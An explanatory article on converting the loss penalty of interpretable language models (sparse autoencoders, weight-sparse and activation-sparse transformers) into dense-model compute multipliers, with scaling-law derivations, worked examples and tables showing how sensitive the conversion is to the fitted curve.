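# Expressing interpretability taxes as effective-compute multipliers

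## What a compute-equivalent interpretability tax says

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network arrives at those predictions. They can make this easier by changing the network, either by training it under constraints that keep its internals simple, or by recoding its internals into simpler terms and having it continue computing from the recoded version. The changed model usually predicts worse than an ordinary one. The interpretability tax is this drop in ability, or the extra computation needed to make up for it. Several research groups have stated the tax in terms of computation, for instance by reporting that a modified model predicts only as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth as much compute.

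A compute-equivalent interpretability tax relies on a curve that relates how well a model predicts to how much compute was used to train it.

### Loss, compute and the curve between them

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and one that guessed evenly among 2,048 tokens would have a loss of 7.62. A loss of 2.8 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 6%.

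Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists mostly of large matrices of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In a dense transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and any number of activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text) can be active at once. The usual estimate of a dense transformer's training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and training takes about three times that, as *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) sets out, because each step must also run backwards through the network to compute the adjustments to the weights. The estimate leaves out part of the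 compute used by attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. *SMELT* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, includes that compute and so gets more than 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula in which loss has a minimum, called the irreducible loss. This minimum represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Only the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as models grow.

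A compute budget alone does not determine the loss. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used the same budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher (about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of 6) but trained on more than four times as many tokens, and it clearly outperformed Gopher. A reference curve for dense models should therefore record the lowest loss attainable at each budget, with parameters and tokens in good proportion. If the models behind the curve are badly proportioned, they need more compute than necessary to reach any given loss, and the curve will understate the interpretability tax of any model compared with them.

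The curve is shallow. A fit for modern transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) implies that ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, and twice the compute about 6%. The curve can also be quite predictable. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which concerns networks whose units communicate in pulses, a curve fitted to small runs predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a run with ten times more compute than any of them, and the run reached 2.76. It remains unclear why cross-entropy loss (the full name of the loss defined above) should follow a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The curve describes results over some range of compute budgets, so a conversion outside that range depends entirely on extrapolation.

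### Why interpretable models predict worse

Dense models are hard to read partly because of superposition. A network seems to represent far more features, such as "this is a noun" or "this phrase is about a flaw", than it has dimensions, so it packs them into overlapping directions, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The common remedy is sparsity. If only a few parts of the network take part in any one computation, a person may be able to follow it. Methods differ in where they impose sparsity.

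A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the activations of a finished model. It describes each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set the number of active entries directly, by keeping the largest few and zeroing the rest. Their biggest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, has 16 million entries. To measure how much the reconstruction misses, they substitute it for the model's activations at one layer during the forward pass and run the later layers on it. The reconstruction is never exact, and the later layers are not retrained to use it, so errors in anything they rely on for prediction raise the loss.

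Weight-sparse models are trained under the constraint from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. After each training step they keep the largest weights in every matrix and zero the rest, gradually tightening the limit, so each neuron ends up with only a few connections. This makes circuits, the parts of the network that suffice for a given task, smaller. Across a set of simple Python tasks, they were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model of similar loss. The circuit for choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At a fixed total size, however, making the weights sparser also raises the loss, because it leaves fewer connections for training to use.

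The term does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some blocks of their weights, because nearly all the weights within each block are nonzero.

An activation-sparse model limits how many internal units can be active on each token but does not restrict the weights. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built one, the ParityTransformer, in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each MLP (the feed-forward block in every layer), a bottleneck rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and the MLP receives nothing else. The bottleneck resembles a spliced autoencoder, but it is present throughout training, so the surrounding weights can adjust to it. At an equal number of training tokens, this adjustment makes up for only some of what the bottleneck discards, and the ParityTransformer needs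 several times as many tokens as a dense model to reach about the same loss.

The last two categories overlap a little because the weight-sparse models also have a mild limit on activations, with 1 in 4 allowed to be nonzero. These models are named for their much stricter limit on weights.

### The conversion, and why people want it

A compute-equivalent interpretability tax compares the compute used to train an interpretable model with the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. If the interpretable model is a modified version of a finished model, the comparison uses the compute that went into the original. For example, if the original took 10²² FLOP to train and the modified version has the same loss as a dense model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, the modification has lost nine tenths of the compute by this measure. Both losses must be measured on the same text, tokenized in the same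 way. A loss in nats per token on Python code with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens isn't comparable to one on English web pages with a much larger vocabulary.

A compute multiplier is easier to interpret than a raw increase in loss. In the example above, an increase of 0.1 nats lowers the probability of the correct token from about 6.1% to about 5.5%, and few readers could tell how serious that is. Gao and colleagues raised the same problem with raw losses in their work on autoencoders. They also rejected the usual alternative, which scores a reconstruction by how much of the damage it avoids compared with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. They argued that pretraining compute is a more natural yardstick, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), expressed the loss in performance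 as "roughly 10x less compute".

An interpretability tax stated as a compute multiplier seems to need no explanation, which makes it useful but also easy to misread. Where loss falls slowly with compute, a small error in the loss becomes a larger error in the multiplier. The multiplier also depends on the model's starting loss. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a share of the remaining reducible loss, so 0.1 nats corresponds to more compute for a strong model near the loss floor than for a weak one far above it.

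### Where the unit comes from

Interpretability researchers borrowed the unit from research on AI progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out to measure how much algorithms had improved, apart from faster chips and bigger budgets. Scores were a poor guide, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than going from 89% to 94%. So they held performance constant and measured the training compute needed to reach it. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, with 44 times less training compute.

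They also defined "effective compute" as the amount of computation that the old methods, merely scaled up, would have needed to reach current capabilities. They estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

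A footnote in "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" shows how much a compute multiplier can depend on the chosen target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the paper's estimate of the efficiency gain since AlexNet would have been 30 times rather than 44. The multiplier changes by about a third because accuracy hardly improves late in training while compute keeps accumulating. Converting a language model's loss into compute is just as sensitive to small differences in the target.

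Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the idea to improvements made after the main training run, such as giving a model a calculator or a web browser. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, their "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. They put the gain above 20 on several benchmarks for Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools, because Toolformer beat GPT-3, which they estimated had taken 20 times the compute to train. An interpretability tax is the same calculation for a change that makes the model worse, so C′ is smaller than C.

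They caution that a compute-equivalent gain holds only for one benchmark and one family of models, and that a gain of 5 does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute. In their survey, training a model to follow human instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language benchmarks. The same doubt applies to a tax computed from average loss, which also rests on a single measure of performance.

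The habit has since spread to policy writing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-modelling performance has halved about every eight months since 2012.

### Three published figures

Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4, with the 16-million-entry autoencoder spliced in, has the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of dense models of comparable capability. Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense transformer of similar capability.

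Mack and colleagues compare their range with the one for weight-sparse models and place the ParityTransformer between those models and methods that analyse a finished network. This is reasonable as a rough ordering, but the figures measure different things. The GPT-4 figure measures how complete a description is, based on how much of the model's predictive ability remains when one layer has to pass through the dictionary. Nobody has to use ten times more compute, and users can still use the original GPT-4. The weight-sparse range measures the compute needed to build and run a separate model that is sparse throughout. The ParityTransformer range also concerns a model trained from scratch, but it covers only training, and it counts slower processing on the hardware as well as the extra tokens. The autoencoder and the ParityTransformer therefore need not require similar amounts of compute, even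 though the autoencoder's factor of ten falls inside the ParityTransformer's range of 8 to 14.

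## Turning a loss gap into dense-model compute

The conversion turns two measured losses and a curve fitted to dense models into an amount of compute. It has five steps: measure the ordinary and the interpretable model on the same text, train or collect dense models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses, find the compute at which the curve reaches the interpretable model's loss, and carry the errors through to the answer. The arithmetic is the same whatever made the model worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to express the damage from repeating documents in the training data as compute, and includes all the constants needed to redo the calculation.

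### Measuring the two losses

Both models must be scored on the same held-out tokens, which must not appear in the training data of either model or of the dense models behind the curve. Chudnovsky and colleagues set aside about 150 million tokens for this. Using identical tokens also removes some noise, because a passage that is hard to predict raises both losses. It is easy to end up scoring models on different tokens. In *DUEL* (2026), which compares text-diffusion models with left-to-right ones, the test set was 800 fixed sequences, but six of the diffusion models have scores for only 632 to 760 of them.

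Comparing models with different tokenizers requires a common unit of loss, such as nats per byte of text. Changing the unit scales the loss gap and the reducible loss by the same factor, so the compute multiplier, which depends only on their ratio, stays the same. The irreducible loss does change, so a value fitted with one tokenizer can't be used with another.

The irreducible loss also depends on the text and on the models used for the fit. Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained 2.365 nats per token on educational web pages. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how transformers encode word position, reports 0.641 on a general web corpus. Each number is the level at which a particular fitted curve flattens out, and the gap between them is larger than the real difference in how predictable the English is in the two corpora. Most of the trouble with these conversions comes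 from this dependence on the fit.

### Fitting the reference curve

The usual reference curve is

L(C) = E + K · C^(−g)

Here L is the loss of a dense model trained with C FLOP, and E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The term K · C^(−g) is the reducible loss. K sets its size, and g sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten divides the reducible loss by 10^g.

Hoffmann and colleagues found the best dense model at each budget in three ways. In one, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each, and took the lowest loss on any training curve at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to locate the best size. For the remaining method they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

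L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With C = 6ND, the lowest loss for a given budget comes from letting N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the exponent of the reference curve is

g = αβ/(α + β)

The published values are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so g is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154.

Researchers with fewer runs can skip the two-variable formula and fit loss directly as a function of compute, L(C). *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes this method, which uses only the lowest-loss run at each level of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted L(C) to six models of 34 to 344 million parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and got L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.317). They acknowledge that six points are barely enough to determine three constants.

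### From a loss to a multiplier

Solving the curve for compute gives the equivalent dense compute of any loss L:

C*(L) = (K/(L − E))^(1/g)

Suppose the ordinary model lies on the curve with reducible loss R, and the interpretable model's loss is higher by a gap d. The curve assigns them (K/R)^(1/g) and (K/(R + d))^(1/g) FLOP. Dividing one by the other cancels K and leaves the multiplier:

(1 + d/R)^(1/g)

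In the repeated-data study, the most damaged 344-million-parameter run ended about 0.65 nats above the floor. The fitted curve predicts 0.564 for an undamaged run of that size. The ratio is 1.15, and raising it to the power 1/0.317 gives 1.57, so the run was equivalent to an undamaged one with about 64% of the compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues report 67%. Ending 0.64 nats above the floor instead of 0.65 would account for the difference, so a change of 0.01 nats in the loss moves the result by about three percentage points.

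With g = 0.154, the power is about 6.5 and the conversion is even more sensitive. For a gap of 0.20 nats, the multiplier is 1.4^6.5, or about 9, if the ordinary model has a reducible loss of 0.5 nats. If the reducible loss is 0.3 nats, the multiplier is 1.67^6.5, or about 28. The reducible loss is the measured loss minus the fitted floor, E, so for a dense model with a loss of 2.19 nats, raising E from 1.69 to 1.89 roughly triples the multiplier.

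For small gaps, the natural logarithm of the multiplier is roughly d/(gR), where gR is the slope of the reference curve at the ordinary model's loss, in nats per unit of log compute. Dense models with losses on either side of that value determine the slope fairly well, even when they leave E and g individually uncertain. For large gaps, the curvature and the separate values of E and g also matter.

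### How far the floor can move

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the best-known reference curve by recovering 245 of the original data points from a published figure and refitting the two-variable formula. The original optimizer had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded β, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit has E = 1.82 (standard error 0.03), α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives g = 0.178. It excludes five runs with very few tokens per parameter. Including them raises E to 1.89 and g to 0.196.

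Changing only the exponent, to g = 0.178, lowers the tax from 9 to 6.6 at a reducible loss of 0.5 nats and from 28 to 18 at 0.3 nats. But the refit also increases the loss floor, which lowers the reducible loss of any given model and so raises the tax. The table gives the tax under each complete fit for the same gap of 0.20 nats, at three losses of the ordinary model.

| Fit | E | g | Dense loss 2.69 | Dense loss 2.19 | Dense loss 1.99 |
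|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 3.3 | 9 | 28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, five runs left out | 1.82 | 0.178 | 3.2 | 11 | 75 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 3.1 | 14 | about 270 |

At a loss of 2.69, the choice of fit hardly matters. The floors differ by 0.2 nats, but the exponents compensate, and the slope gR is between 0.154 and 0.157 in all three fits. At 1.99, the fits give answers that differ by a factor of ten. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from a colour scale that stops at 2.00, so this column lies just outside the range where data constrain the fits.

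E and g therefore have to come from the same fit. If the formula leaves out the floor E, g has to come from a fit without one. *The qs Inequality* (2026) leaves irreducible loss out of its formula for the size of the dense model equivalent to a mixture-of-experts model, on the grounds that including it would only rescale the result. The rescaling can be large, since setting E to zero while keeping g = 0.154 reduces the multiplier from 9 to 1.8. An exponent fitted without a floor is much smaller, which makes up for most of that reduction, at least within the range of the data.

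Karypis and colleagues tested how tightly a small set of runs constrains the loss floor. They found that every floor between 0.3 and 1.0 nats fitted their five dense models, which ranged from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with a typical error below 0.006 nats. They were trying to measure improvements of only 0.003 to 0.010 nats. At their largest scale, the estimated efficiency gain ranged from 0.98 to 1.12 depending on the floor, and a value below 1 is impossible because the new method had the lower loss.

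An interpretability tax usually involves a bigger gap, and their table shows that the choice of floor matters less there. At a loss of 2.32 nats, about that of their largest models, a gap of 0.20 nats converts to a multiplier of 6.6 with the lowest of those floors and 7.7 with the highest. The range is narrow because the equivalent dense compute falls between models they trained, where the curves differ little.

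Curves that fit the same training runs well can give very different compute estimates outside the trained range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted four published series of runs with the standard method. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a single target loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Some of that spread reflects a poor optimizer, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better optimization wouldn't remove all of it, because on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the smallest possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75. Most of a tax of 100 read from an extrapolated curve could therefore come from the choice of fit.

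This is compatible with *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which perturbs the original analysis and finds that its guidance on dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens is robust. That guidance doesn't determine the loss floor.

### Reading between measured models, and carrying the error

It is safest to read the compute off the curve between two dense models, one with a higher loss than the interpretable model and one with a lower loss, and this hardly needs a formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins the losses of neighbouring models with straight lines and reads the compute off those lines. Karypis and colleagues do the same against the logarithm of compute, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) takes logarithms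 of both loss and compute.

Drawing a straight line between two dense models overestimates the compute needed to reach a given loss, and so understates the tax, because the true loss curve lies below the line. The error is serious when neighbouring models differ tenfold in compute and the axis is plain compute. It is smaller on a logarithmic axis, where the curve is much straighter. Past either end of the data the bias reverses, because the extended line runs below the true curve. An interpretable model with a higher loss than the smallest dense model therefore gets too little equivalent compute, and its tax comes out too high. Training a smaller dense model fixes this and takes little compute.

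Random variation between runs matters little for gaps of this size. Karypis and colleagues trained a 217-million-parameter model from three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002 nats. *Hyperparameter Transfer* puts the noise between identical runs at about 0.1% of the loss. In the example with a multiplier of 9, an error of 0.002 nats in either loss changes the multiplier by 2 or 3%.

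Errors in the curve need more care because E and g are correlated, so separate error bars on each would mislead. The usual method is to bootstrap by repeatedly resampling the dense runs with replacement, refitting all the constants, and recomputing the multiplier. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 resamples of their 240 runs for their standard errors. With only half a dozen models, resampling provides little information, and leaving out one model at a time is a reasonable substitute. Chudnovsky and colleagues did this and found that their largest figure was stable.

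They also give a useful rule of thumb, that a 1% change in L − E moves the equivalent compute by about 1/g percent. That is 3% on their curve and 6.5% with g = 0.154. The percentage is of the distance to the floor, so the same absolute error does more harm to a better model. (They write that their smaller models sit closer to the floor and are therefore less certain, but their own curve has it the other way round, with the 34-million-parameter model about 2.4 nats above the floor.)

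Neither method detects when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their frontier, and power laws fitted to its first, middle and last thirds gave different projections. When a multiplier depends on extrapolation, the range across all curves that fit the data nearly equally well represents the uncertainty better than a standard error around one of them. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm to compute this range.

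### Backward and forward multipliers

The calculation so far gives the backward multiplier. It starts from the interpretable model's loss and finds the smaller dense model that matches it. The forward multiplier starts from the dense model's loss and estimates how much compute an interpretable model would need to reach it. People tend to quote the two interchangeably, but the forward multiplier needs more evidence, because it requires a second curve fitted to interpretable models of several sizes. An autoencoder spliced into one finished model gives only one point on that curve, so it can only support a backward multiplier.

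*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) defines the multiplier at a given loss as the ratio of the compute amounts at which two fitted curves reach that loss. On a plot with compute along the horizontal axis, this is the horizontal distance between the curves. The definition covers both the backward multiplier, which is taken at the interpretable model's loss, and the forward multiplier, which is taken at the dense model's lower loss.

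Let the interpretable models follow E′ + K′ · C^(−g′). The ratio at loss L is then

(K′/(L − E′))^(1/g′) ÷ (K/(L − E))^(1/g)

L drops out only if E′ = E and g′ = g, leaving the constant (K′/K)^(1/g). The interpretable curve is then the dense curve shifted along the log-compute axis. For curves of this form, the backward and forward multipliers agree at every scale if and only if both equalities hold.

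Take again a dense model with a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, an interpretable model 0.20 nats worse at the same compute, and g = 0.154. The backward multiplier is 9 whatever the interpretable curve looks like elsewhere. The forward multiplier depends on it entirely:

- If the interpretable curve is the dense curve moved sideways, the forward multiplier is also 9.
- If both have the same floor but the interpretable exponent is 0.12, it is about 16.
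- If the interpretable models have a floor 0.20 nats higher and are otherwise the same, it is 28.
- If their floor is more than 0.5 nats above the dense one, no amount of compute is enough.

A common shortcut also gives 28. It calculates how much more compute a *dense* model would need to lower its loss by 0.20 nats. This equals the forward multiplier only if the gap stays at 0.20 nats at every scale.

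Whether real curves run parallel has to be checked case by case. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with up to 87.5% of their weights at zero. Plotted against the number of nonzero weights, the losses at different sparsities formed nearly parallel lines, so the researchers fitted one law with the same floor and exponents for every sparsity. Under that law, a 75% sparse language model matches a dense one with 2.16 times as many parameters as the sparse model has nonzero weights, for any amount of data. This is a multiplier on model size, and it is constant because of the form of the law. The plots support that form over the range tested, which stops far short of models with 99.9% of their weights at zero.

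Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, fitted a separate loss curve to each architecture, which is the better practice when the runs allow it. Their design, NESTOR, routes tokens through only some of its attention and feed-forward weights. From each measured NESTOR loss they drew a horizontal line to the other curves. At the largest scale, a dense transformer would need 4.1 times NESTOR's compute to match its loss, and a mixture-of-experts model would need 1.22 times. The exponents for NESTOR and the mixture-of-experts models agree to three digits, but their fitted floors differ, so even the multiplier between these two isn't strictly constant. In *DUEL* the exponents differ too, and whether the compute gap widens or narrows with scale depends on how the diffusion models' loss is estimated.

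### Choosing the dense reference

Any weakness in the dense models used to fit the curve, not just a bad ratio of parameters to tokens, makes the backward multiplier too small. It also shrinks the forward multiplier, because a badly trained dense model is easier to match.

Compute-optimal dense models, each with a good ratio of tokens to parameters and a tuned learning rate, avoid this bias but take the most compute to train. They also raise a difficulty when the ordinary model isn't compute-optimal. Developers often train on far more tokens than the optimum to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A model with ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter has used about 1.6 times the compute its loss requires, according to the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Dividing its actual training compute by the equivalent dense compute would give a tax of about 1.6 even for the unmodified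 model. One solution is to use C* for the ordinary model too, so that both amounts come from the curve. The other is to train the reference models at the ordinary model's ratio of tokens to parameters, as Chu and colleagues did by using 50 tokens per active parameter throughout.

A reference that takes less work to produce keeps the model's size and trains it on fewer tokens. Accepting a higher loss should also allow a smaller model, so this reference understates the multiplier. For a compute-optimal dense model with a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give a multiplier of about 7 for the 0.20-nat gap, instead of 9. The understatement is modest here but grows with the gap.

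Intermediate checkpoints of a single run require no extra training, but they are the most misleading option. Training normally ends with the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, falling close to zero, and much of the final improvement in loss happens as it falls. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a mid-run checkpoint has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point, and that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly hurts the result. They think this partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. Checkpoints also have the fixed-size bias, and both errors make the tax look smaller. A separate run with a schedule that ends at the right point removes the learning-rate error.

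Using an existing family of dense models avoids training new ones, but it can make the estimated tax too low or too high. Developers have often trained models of very different sizes on the same number of tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens. In such a family, the small models have too many tokens for their size and the large ones too few, so most have a higher loss than the best attainable with their compute, and the tax comes out too low. A family trained on different text from the interpretable model will also do worse on the held-out text, which again lowers the estimate. But if the family has a newer architecture or better data than the interpretable model, it reaches the same loss with less compute. The multiplier then includes several years of general progress in training, and the tax comes out too high.

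In pruning, researchers remove weights from a trained model and train it further. Frantar and colleagues argue that comparing the pruned model with the original is unfair because the pruned model has had more training. If researchers prune half the weights of a model trained for 100,000 steps, the right reference is a dense model half the size, trained for 200,000 steps plus enough to match the compute used for pruning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* notes that badly scaled hyperparameters worsen the compute-optimal curve. A team that tunes its interpretable model carefully but uses default settings for its dense baseline will therefore report too small a tax. The same happens when the baseline is undertrained, as it is for the ParityTransformer.

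## Sparse autoencoders: from spliced loss to a share of pretraining compute

Splicing an autoencoder into a finished model gives an unusually clean loss gap, because the weights, text and tokenizer are the same in both measurements and the whole difference comes from the reconstruction. Converting that gap into compute still requires a reference curve. The best-known conversion is OpenAI's figure of 10% of pretraining compute for GPT-4, which it published without such a curve.

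### Splicing and recovered loss

Most splices replace the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on held-out text up to the chosen layer and take the activation vector at every token position.
2. Multiply each vector by the autoencoder's encoder matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the dictionary. Keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero.
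3. Add up the directions of the surviving entries, each weighted by its score. The sum is the reconstruction.
4. Put the reconstructions in place of the original vectors and run the remaining layers with their weights untouched.
5. Average the loss over the text and subtract the intact model's loss on the same tokens.

Gao and colleagues shift and rescale each vector before encoding it, so anyone splicing in one of their autoencoders has to reverse this before step 4. After a residual-stream splice, the later layers get information about the text only from the reconstructions. After a splice at the output of a single MLP or attention block, they get much more, because the splice doesn't change what other blocks have already written to the residual stream.

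For years the usual way to report the result was "loss recovered":

(L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_zero is the loss after zero ablation, which sets the activations at the site to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zero ablation scores 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests a dictionary that takes less memory to store, still uses this formula for splices into a 70-million-parameter model.

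The score is so generous because L_zero is very high. Zeroing the residual stream midway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text, and the later layers then run on an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a body of text. This does less damage, so it gives a stricter score for the same splice. It also requires choosing which text to average over.

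### The 2024 exchange

The proposal to use compute instead came up in a comment thread. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind announced their paper *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* on the AI Alignment Forum. A gated autoencoder separately determines which entries are active and how strongly each one fires. The paper's opening figure plots loss recovered against the number of active entries at three sites in layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and the gated version does better than the standard one.

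Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper, asked why zero ablation should be the baseline. In his experiments, zero ablation destroyed the loss completely, so he doubted that recovering 90% of the loss meant much. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, though GPT-2 explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested reporting "the equivalent compute efficiency hit".

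Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. He thought a compute figure would be nice to have but that getting precise enough scaling laws was difficult. He pointed out that the choice didn't affect the paper's claim, since rescaling the loss can't change which of two autoencoders does better.

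His co-author Arthur Conmy said they had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. He objected that the compute figure takes a lot of resources to calculate, because it requires facts about smaller language models as well as the autoencoder. He also objected that it transfers poorly between sites, since splicing barely affects the loss at an attention layer, affects it more at an MLP, and affects it most in the residual stream. Gao answered that smaller models take few resources compared with the big one, and that many model series already include them. He said differences between sites are a problem for any score based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy later edited his comment to withdraw the objection about sites, as one could always rescale the compute figure too.

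Nanda is right that the baseline doesn't affect how two autoencoders at the same site rank, because they share a denominator. It does affect any judgment of whether the better one is good in absolute terms. Of the objections, his concern about precision has held up best, though it is weaker when the spliced loss falls between the losses of dense models.

### The GPT-4 figure

Gao and colleagues used the measure themselves two months later. They trained the GPT-4 autoencoder on residual-stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the network because they wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead entries, which never activate, and in some of their tests up to 90% of entries were dead. They prevented most dead entries by starting the encoder as a transposed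 copy of the decoder and by training dead entries to predict what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million entries ended up dead.

The paper's main text scores this autoencoder at 10% of pretraining compute, and a footnote adds "for completeness" that its zero-ablation score is 98.2%.

The passage doesn't include the losses behind these scores, the number of active entries, or a reference curve, and none of the paper's figures plots language-model loss against pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues did have the models needed for such a curve. They also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup and were pretrained with as little as about a millionth of its compute. That series is close to an ideal reference. The 10% figure probably came from it, but the paper doesn't describe the conversion, so an outsider can't check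 it.

The two scores allow a partial reconstruction of the losses. Under a curve with a floor, a backward multiplier of ten means that the spliced model's reducible loss is 10^g times GPT-4's. That factor is 1.43 with the exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues and 1.51 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. If GPT-4's own curve had a similar exponent, the splice added about 40 to 50% to its reducible loss. The reducible loss itself remains unknown. With the Hoffmann exponent, a reducible loss of 0.3 nats would imply a gap of 0.13 nats and, given the 98.2% score, a zero-ablated loss about 7 nats above the intact one. A reducible loss of 0.7 nats would imply a gap of 0.30 nats and a zero-ablated loss about 17 nats above the intact one. Both cases are consistent with everything in the paper.

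### One gap, two scores

The same damage can appear as 98% of the loss recovered or as a tenfold compute multiplier, as the following example shows. Its losses are assumed, not measured on GPT-4. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.19 nats, the spliced model 2.40 and the zero-ablated model 12.69. Splicing adds 0.21 nats, compared with 10.5 for zero ablation, so the splice recovers 98% of the loss. With the floor of 1.69 and exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible loss rises from 0.50 to 0.71 nats, a factor of 1.42, and the compute multiplier is about 10.

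The next table keeps the intact and zero-ablated losses and varies the splice.

| Loss recovered | Gap (nats) | Spliced loss (nats) | Backward multiplier | Share of compute left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 98% | 0.21 | 2.40 | 10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 2.72 | about 110 | 0.9% |
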